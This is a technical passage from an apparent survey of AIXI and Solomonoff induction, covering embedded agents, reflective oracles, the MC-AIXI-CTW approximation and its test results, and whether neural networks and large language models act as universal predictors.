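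They also proved that the agent becomes more confident of surviving as it gets older. For example, if it starts with equal weights for a safe environment and one with a 10 per cent chance of ending in each cycle, it gives more weight to the safe environment after each cycle it survives.

| Cycles survived | Weight of the dangerous environment | Estimated chance of death in the next cycle |
|---|---|---|
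| 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05% |

The agent can never observe its own death, so its experience of surviving risks can only reassure it. That is reasonable for risks it has already survived fifty times, but it gives the agent no direct evidence about a risk it has never faced, such as a falling anvil.

Bensinger doubts that AIXI could come to expect death for the right reasons. He argues that for any program that reproduces the history and then outputs "death" forever, some simpler program reproduces the same history and continues as before. A commenter replies that AIXI's class already includes programs that run forever without further output, and that one of these could be the most plausible hypothesis in some situations. For example, a program that models the physics of the camera might stop sending percepts when the camera is crushed. Both this program and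 one that continues with a black image would need a rule for what happens when the signal fails, and which is shorter depends on details that nobody has calculated.

### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to include the agent in its model of the world is to predict the entire history, actions as well as percepts. Wyeth and Hutter examine such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It uses the ordinary universal mixture for sequences and treats the history as a single string of alternating actions and percepts. It evaluates an action using the mixture's prediction of the percept that would follow.

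The agent's own action now counts as evidence. Suppose it is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma and gives equal weight to two hypotheses, "both players cooperate" and "both players defect".

| | Expected reward for cooperating | Expected reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, if it gives the other player an even chance of cooperating | 1.5 | 3 |
| Joint AIXI | 3 | 1 |

If joint AIXI cooperates, its action rules out the hypothesis that both players defect, so it expects the other player to cooperate too. Joint AIXI is therefore following evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. AIXI follows causal decision theory, which counts only the action's effects.

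Treating actions as evidence can also make learning harder. An environment that only echoes the agent's action returns percept 1 for action 1 and percept 0 for action 0. AIXI learns this environment easily. If a 30-bit program describes the echo, dominance guarantees that AIXI's mixture always gives the whole series of echoed percepts a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰.

In joint AIXI, a hypothesis about the percepts can lose weight because it predicted the actions badly. Suppose the echo hypothesis has weight 0.8 and gives each action probability ½. A rival with weight 0.2 correctly predicts action 1 but wrongly predicts that percept 0 will follow. When the agent takes action 1, the weights become 0.4 and 0.2 before normalisation, so the probability given to percept 0 rises from 20 to 33 per cent. AIXI's mixture treats the action only as an input, so this probability stays at 20 per cent.

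The percept 1 then rules out this rival, but the mixture contains infinitely many others. Using an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge on the echo. The probability it gives to the whole series of echoed percepts falls to zero. No program can print such a sequence of actions, because if one could, Solomonoff's predictor would converge on the complete history.

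Solomonoff's rescaling, which makes the predicted probabilities add up to 1, prevents this failure. With it, joint AIXI's predictions converge in every never-ending deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably does not extend to random environments, but they leave the question open.

Joint AIXI's policy is too hard to compute to be among its own hypotheses, so there is no useful guarantee about its actions. These results therefore assume that an adversary chooses the actions. But joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the damaging sequence. Nobody has shown whether it learns to behave well in ordinary environments.

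Another possible change is to let each hypothesis predict actions but update its weight only on percepts. The rival in the example would then gain no weight from predicting action 1. The resulting mixture dominates AIXI's, so it also gives the echoed percepts at least a fixed fraction of their true probability.

### How a reflective oracle answers

None of these changes puts the agent among its own hypotheses. Simply adding programs for such agents to the class leads to a contradiction, because a program could obtain a prediction of its own output and then output the opposite. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described the reflective oracle, which avoids this contradiction.

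The oracle answers questions of the form "Does program p output 1 with a probability above q?", where p may use random numbers and may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below q. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of answering yes.

Suppose a program tries to contradict the oracle's prediction of its output. It queries the oracle on whether it outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

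| Chance that the oracle says yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rule requires | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |

The oracle has to answer yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability ½, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. If the query used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70 per cent of the time. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

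Some programs never output anything, and the oracle assigns their missing probability to one of the possible outputs, so the predictions always add up to 1. A program can determine a probability to any precision by querying the oracle on whether the probability exceeds ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on.

### A grain of truth

A Bayesian player has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive weight to the true environment, which includes the other players. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such players learn to predict each other in a repeated game. It is hard to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. If the class consists of all computable policies, the best response is often uncomputable and therefore outside the class.

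Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein solved this problem in 2016 by using every program that may consult a fixed reflective oracle. The class contains all computable environments, and the agent itself belongs to it because a program with the oracle can choose the best action. To compare actions α and β, with values between 0 and 1, the agent asks about a program that works as follows:

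1. It tosses a coin to select α or β.
2. It picks a future cycle at random, with nearer cycles more likely in proportion to the discount.
3. It simulates the agent and its environment up to that cycle, starting with the selected action, and generates a 1 with a probability equal to the reward there and a 0 otherwise.
4. If it selected α, it outputs this digit. If it selected β, it outputs the opposite digit.

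This program outputs 1 with probability ½ + (V(α) − V(β))/2. If α is worth 0.6 and β is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds ½, receives the answer yes and takes α. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal. The simulation in step 3 may contain agents that consult the oracle, including the agent that asked the question.

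In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If either player's choice were predictable, the other would exploit it. The only consistent solution is for each player to show heads half the time, and the oracle's random answers produce this behavior.

A grain of truth does not guarantee that the agents act well. An AIXI that uses a reflective oracle can still have a dogmatic prior and avoid the actions that would refute it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore also studied Thompson sampling agents, and proved that they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable environment with several agents, meaning that no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, so the oracle alone doesn't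 produce the cooperation Yudkowsky wanted.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) extends this work. Bayesian players that know the rules of a repeated game converge in the sense of Kalai and Lehrer. If the rules are unknown, the guarantee again requires Thompson sampling. The paper also applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own behaviour.

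### Self-AIXI

One such agent is Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions with a Bayesian mixture of policies, which it updates by observing its own actions. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as predicted. AIXI instead plans every later action by searching through all possible futures.

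Suppose action W gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task. Action X gives nothing at first but allows a second choice, where Y gives 1 and Z gives 0. AIXI plans to choose Y after X, so it values X at 1 and takes it. If Self-AIXI predicts a 70 per cent chance that it will choose Y after X, it values X at 0.7 and also takes it. It then chooses Y, which raises its estimate for next time. But if its initial estimate is 20 per cent, it values X at only 0.2 and takes W.

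Catt and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the proof assumes that the policy class contains an optimal policy, and that a reflective oracle can satisfy this assumption. They add that Self-AIXI's prior treats its policy and environment as independent. Its own choice to cooperate therefore gives it no evidence about what a copy will do.

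### Universes instead of environments

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this independence assumption. Each hypothesis its agents consider describes a whole universe, including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. An agent can then learn about others by observing itself, and vice versa.

A prior that favours short programs makes this connection automatically. Suppose the agent's own policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe that contains the agent and an exact copy needs those 1,000 bits plus perhaps 20 more to specify the copy. A universe with an unrelated agent of the same complexity needs about 2,000 bits. There are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such unrelated agents, so together they outweigh the copy by about a million to one. If an unrelated agent would match each of the agent's moves only half the time, about twenty matching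 moves in a row make the two possibilities equally likely. If the prior treated the agents as independent, it would take about a thousand matching moves.

An agent with such beliefs may cooperate with its copy for the reason Yudkowsky gave, because its choice is evidence of what the copy will do. The two agents don't have to be identical. Meulemans and colleagues mention AI systems built from the same base model, organisms that share genes, and agents that independently found the same solution to a problem. They prove that with a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

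Two kinds of equilibrium apply to these agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given the true similarities between the agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, it is optimal given what the agent believes about those similarities. Agents with a grain of truth provably converge approximately to the subjective kind. This does not guarantee cooperation, because beliefs about actions an agent never takes can remain wrong. For example, if two copies always defect, each could go on believing that if it cooperated, the other would still defect.

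Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles to obtain the grain of truth, and their class includes all computable universes. Their agents can therefore predict other agents that are predicting them, without an endless regress. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012 by modeling the agent as just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter say that this model seems to capture every problem of an agent inside its world, but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

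### What the oracle leaves open

The 2016 work includes a limit-computable reflective oracle, so an AIXI that uses it has an anytime algorithm with randomised choices. This is a better result than any proved for exactly optimal AIXI, but the algorithm has no time bound. The theory also does not limit how much computation an agent may use. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation because it is unclear how such an agent would evaluate improvements to its own hardware or software. A faster processor is of no use to an agent with unlimited computation. It might benefit AIXI-tl greatly, but AIXI-tl's policy programs cannot simulate AIXI-tl even at its present speed.

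There are also many reflective oracles. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with a probability above ½. It outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if the answer is no, so either answer is correct. Answering yes half the time is also consistent. The definition doesn't favour any of these options, and different choices produce different versions of AIXI. The theorems assume that all the agents use the same oracle, so an agent may have no grain of truth about another agent that uses a different oracle.

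## Approximations that have been run

With policy programs of up to 100 bits, AIXI-tl would take about 10³³ steps per cycle, far too many for any computer. An agent that can run needs fewer hypotheses and a way to plan with less computation. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) built such an agent, usually known as MC-AIXI-CTW, in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. It replaces the universal mixture of programs with a mixture of suffix trees, and it plans by simulating a limited number of random futures instead of searching all possible ones.

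### Suffix trees in place of programs

A suffix tree predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits just before it. The smallest tree ignores those bits and makes one estimate for the whole sequence. A tree of depth one makes separate estimates for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1, and deeper trees distinguish longer contexts. Each estimate comes from counting. If a context has so far led to a zeros and b ones, the tree gives a 1 in that context a probability of

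(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

Context tree weighting (CTW), which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, averages the predictions of all suffix trees up to a chosen depth. With a maximum depth of one, there are two trees, each with a prior of ½. Suppose a sequence starts with a 0, which serves only as context, and continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

| Bits seen after the first 0 | Probability under the one-estimate tree | Probability under the two-estimate tree | Posterior of the two-estimate tree | Predicted chance that the next bit is 1 |
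|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3/128 | 9/64 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 5/1024 | 25/256 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

After six bits, the two-estimate tree has recorded three ones after a 0 and three zeros after a 1. It assigned the ones probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, which multiply to 5/16. It assigned the zeros the same probabilities, so its probability for all six bits is 25/256. It now assigns a probability of 7/8 to the next bit being a 1, while the other tree assigns 1/2, and the weighted average is 6/7.

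After a million bits of this sequence, CTW's total surprise would be about 22 bits, and it would grow by about one bit each time the length doubled. The total surprise of Solomonoff's learner would never exceed a fixed limit.

There are 26 trees of depth three or less and about 10¹⁸¹ of depth ten or less, but CTW never has to list them. It stores one number for each context n:

P(n) = ½ · KT(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1).

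Here KT(n) is the probability that a single estimate for context n gives to the bits seen in that context, and n0 and n1 are the contexts that look one bit further back. At the maximum depth, P(n) is KT(n). With a maximum depth of ten, a new bit changes P(n) for only 11 contexts. P(n) for the empty context equals the Bayesian mixture of all the trees. Trees with more branches generally start with less weight, so the mixture keeps some of Solomonoff's preference for simple hypotheses.

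Veness and colleagues adapted CTW for an agent by including its actions in the context without predicting them. They also gave each bit of the percept its own mixture of trees.

### Planning by simulation

In one of their test domains, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. It has four actions and 16 possible observations, and it plans eight cycles ahead. Even if we ignore the rewards, there are 64⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible continuations. The agent instead runs 500 simulations per decision, each of which works as follows:

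1. Choose actions that earlier simulations found rewarding or have rarely tried.
2. Draw each percept at random from the CTW mixture, and update the mixture as if the percept were real.
3. On reaching a situation that no earlier simulation has reached, choose the remaining actions at random.
4. Add the total reward to the averages for the actions along the path.

Step 1 uses a score for each action a:

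average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 + C · √(ln T / Tₐ),

where T is the number of simulations that have reached this point, Tₐ is the number that then took action a, and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1, and 90 simulations of action X have averaged 0.6 while 10 of action Y have averaged 0.5. The scores are 0.83 for X and 1.18 for Y, so the next simulation tries Y. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values that full planning would give.

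Because step 2 updates the mixture, the agent can value an action for the information it provides, as AIXI does. But it counts only benefits that arrive within its planning horizon, which is two cycles in one domain and never more than 12. The agent therefore also takes random actions while it is learning, less often as time passes. Veness and colleagues consider the full Bayesian solution to exploration computationally intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically short.

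### Results in small worlds

The next table lists the experience and search that the agent needed to perform optimally or nearly so in eight domains. The second column is the maximum tree depth divided by the number of bits in a cycle. The last column is the average over 5,000 cycles without random exploration.

| Domain | Recent cycles in the context | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Average reward per cycle |
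|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 10.7 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8.7 | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 8.7 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 7.4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 24 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.6 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 5.3 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5.3 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

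In the tiger problem, one door hides gold and the other a tiger. Opening them gives rewards of 10 and −100 respectively. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening the indicated door after listening once has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, but after two matching results it is about +6.7. The agent's trees can represent the rule of waiting for two matching results because the context includes several recent observations. In the extended version, the agent must listen while sitting, then stand up before it opens a door. A simpler planner, which evaluated only the first action and chose all later ones at random, scored −0.97 on this version, compared with 3.97 for the agent's full planner.

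In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. Playing scissors against a random move scores zero on average, and one time in three the opponent wins with rock. The agent can then win the next cycle by playing paper. This opportunity arises in a quarter of all cycles, so the best possible average score is 0.25, which the agent reached. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against the opponent's strategy is 1/18, or about 0.056, which matches the agent's score after rounding. In tic-tac-toe, a win is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 0.67 per move.

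Veness and colleagues also tested two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and their agent matched or outperformed both wherever they could run them. But half a million cycles is a lot for tic-tac-toe, whose rules fit in a very short program. If the agent learns a good move in one position, a suffix tree can't apply it to the same position rotated by 90 degrees, because the observation's bits differ.

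The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent could not see the whole maze. The game has about 10⁶⁰ states, and nobody knows the optimal score. After up to 250,000 cycles, the agent had learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Each cycle took 26 bits and the maximum context depth was 96 bits, so the agent's context covered fewer than four cycles and it could not have learned a map of the maze.

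### Rules that do not fit in a suffix tree

A suffix tree with a maximum depth of 32 cannot learn to predict every bit of a sequence that repeats 100 zeros followed by a 1. After 32 zeros, the tree has the same context for each of the next 69 bits, and only the last of them is a 1. Its best option is to assign a probability of 1/69 to a 1 at each of those bits, which gives a total log loss of about 7.5 bits per repetition, however long the sequence runs. A short program with a counter would soon predict every bit.

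Increasing the depth solves this problem, but some rules then need far too much experience to learn. Suppose actions and percepts are one bit each, and each percept repeats the action the agent took ten cycles earlier. A suffix tree examines the latest bits first, so it has to branch on 20 irrelevant bits before it reaches the one that matters. It must therefore learn 2²¹, or about two million, contexts separately. A program for the same rule only has to store the number ten and an instruction to copy.

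The theoretical guarantee for MC-AIXI-CTW has the same limitation, because it covers only environments in which the next percept depends, in a fixed way, on a fixed number of recent cycles. In those environments, if the trees are deep enough, the total squared prediction error grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of cycles. An environment in which a password from cycle 3 opens a door in cycle 10,000 would require an impossibly deep tree. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

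They suggested letting the trees branch on any yes-or-no question about the history instead of only on the latest bits. With the question "was the action ten cycles ago a 1?", the delayed copy needs only two contexts. In 2014, Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie developed suffix trees that can skip stretches of the context. These trees also handle the delayed copy. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng later combined a generalisation of CTW with questions written in formal logic, and in 2022 they tested their agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks. These changes add useful hypotheses, but the agent still cannot learn a rule unless some combination of the available questions expresses it.

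### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the output of random programs run with a time limit. They used no real data and didn't restrict the hypotheses to one simple form. After training, a network's parameters stay fixed, so it has to recognise the pattern in a new sequence from the part it has already received.

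Such a network can learn to make Bayesian predictions without calculating a posterior. The earlier toy machine has four programs, A to D, with weights in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. In a sample of 15 million outputs, about two million come from C and one million from D, and only these begin with 1101. The outputs of C continue with a 1 and those of D with a 0. To minimise its average surprise, the network must therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to a 1 after 1101, as Solomonoff's learner would on that machine.

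Grau-Moya and colleagues compared several kinds of network, including transformers. For data from random suffix trees, they could use CTW as a nearly ideal baseline, and the better networks predicted almost as well. No computable predictor is ideal for the outputs of a universal machine. Larger networks predicted those outputs better, and larger transformers trained on them also predicted other kinds of sequence better.

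Ebtekar and colleagues mention two projects from 2026. Cowsik and colleagues train the program generator together with the network, so the mix of programs changes during training, and so does the prior that the network learns. Shaw and colleagues train a network to approximate the minimum description length principle, which favours the hypothesis with the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

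### Why a low average loss is not dominance

Dominance requires a predictor to do nearly as well as every hypothesis on every string, but training only reduces the average loss. A given 100-bit program comes up in a random sample with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The chance that it appears even once in a trillion training sequences is less than one in 10¹⁸.

Suppose this program prints a million bits and the network predicts them no better than chance. The network loses a million bits on them, while Solomonoff's learner loses at most 100. But the program is so rare that this failure raises the network's average loss per sequence by less than 10⁻²⁴ bits. No experiment could detect this, so an excellent average score cannot show that a network covers all programs of that length.

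The network may still predict the output well if the output resembles training sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that training data alone cannot explain this success, even if the data come from the Solomonoff prior, because the data do not determine what the network predicts for other sequences. They think researchers should examine which predictions a network's architecture and training method favour before it has seen any data.

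More training cannot remove the gap entirely. A trained network is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument gives a sequence that it never learns. If all the training data come from random programs, the program for this sequence can recreate the network from the training code and the random seed instead of storing its billions of parameters. The program can therefore be fairly short, though it would have to repeat the whole training run before printing its first bit.

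Because the training programs have a time limit, a network can at best learn the mixture of programs that finish in time. Even this mixture may be too hard to compute, because if secure pseudorandom generators exist, some fast programs produce output that no feasible network can predict from the data alone.

### Large language models as universal predictors

Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff induction has regained attention because researchers use it to help explain modern deep learning. A large language model learns to predict text by minimising its total log loss, which is equivalent to compressing the text as well as possible. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this is a form of universal compression with limited resources, and that it improves as models grow. They call their arguments for taking this approach much further "neither complete nor conclusive".

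Ebtekar and colleagues describe one reason why neural networks might favour simple hypotheses. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. If we choose parameters at random until the network fits the data, we are therefore more likely to find one of these simpler functions, much as random input bits favour short programs in the Solomonoff prior. But narrow networks are not the same as short programs, and nobody has shown that this bias extends to all short programs, or what it implies for the training methods used in practice.

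*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues the opposite, that a language model captures statistical patterns in its data rather than the programs that generated them. For example, a compressor that knows only how often each decimal digit of π occurs needs about 3.3 bits per digit, although a short program can generate them all.

The paper tests its claim with a small set of programs that print sequences drawn from three symbols. A program with a description of L bits has weight 2^(−L). A program that repeats one symbol takes 2 bits for its type and log₂ 3 bits for the symbol, which gives a weight of 1/12. A program that repeats a pattern of four symbols takes 2 bits for its type, 2 for the pattern's length and 4 · log₂ 3 for the symbols, which gives a weight of 1/1296. The set is small enough to calculate the ideal predictions exactly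 and compare a network's predictions with them. These experiments use a deliberately small transformer, so its failures would not show that much larger models fail in the same way. The paper therefore also includes direct measurements on large language models.

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a network's architecture together with its training method. To compare AIXI with a trained model, we should first give AIXI the same training data. A specialised learner may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, but AIXI does better once the set is broad enough. One successful prediction by a language model is weak evidence of universality, because the model may have seen many similar cases in training.

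Another approach uses a language model only to propose hypotheses. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, tested it on Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids that usually measure 5 × 5. The solver has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4 proposed six rules for each puzzle, and each rule received a score of

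simplicity × accuracy,

where accuracy is the fraction of cells that the rule predicts correctly. Simplicity falls in a straight line from 1 for the shortest of the six descriptions to 0 for the longest.

The scoring differs from Solomonoff's. The longest of the six rules always scores 0, even if it is the only one that fits every example, whereas Solomonoff's prior would always give it some weight, though less than the others. Barber and colleagues found that their method spread probability more evenly over the rules than ordinary Bayesian averaging did, and they regard this as an advantage. But much of the difference may come from how the two methods treat errors. If one rule gets 96 of 100 cells right and another gets 90, their accuracies differ by a factor of only 1.07. With ten colours and an assumed error rate of 10 per cent, Bayesian averaging would favour the first rule by a factor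 of 81⁶, or about 3 × 10¹¹. Solomonoff induction is even stricter towards a deterministic program, which it eliminates after a single error.

Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not universal. If GPT-4 doesn't propose the right rule, the method cannot find it, no matter how it weights the other rules.
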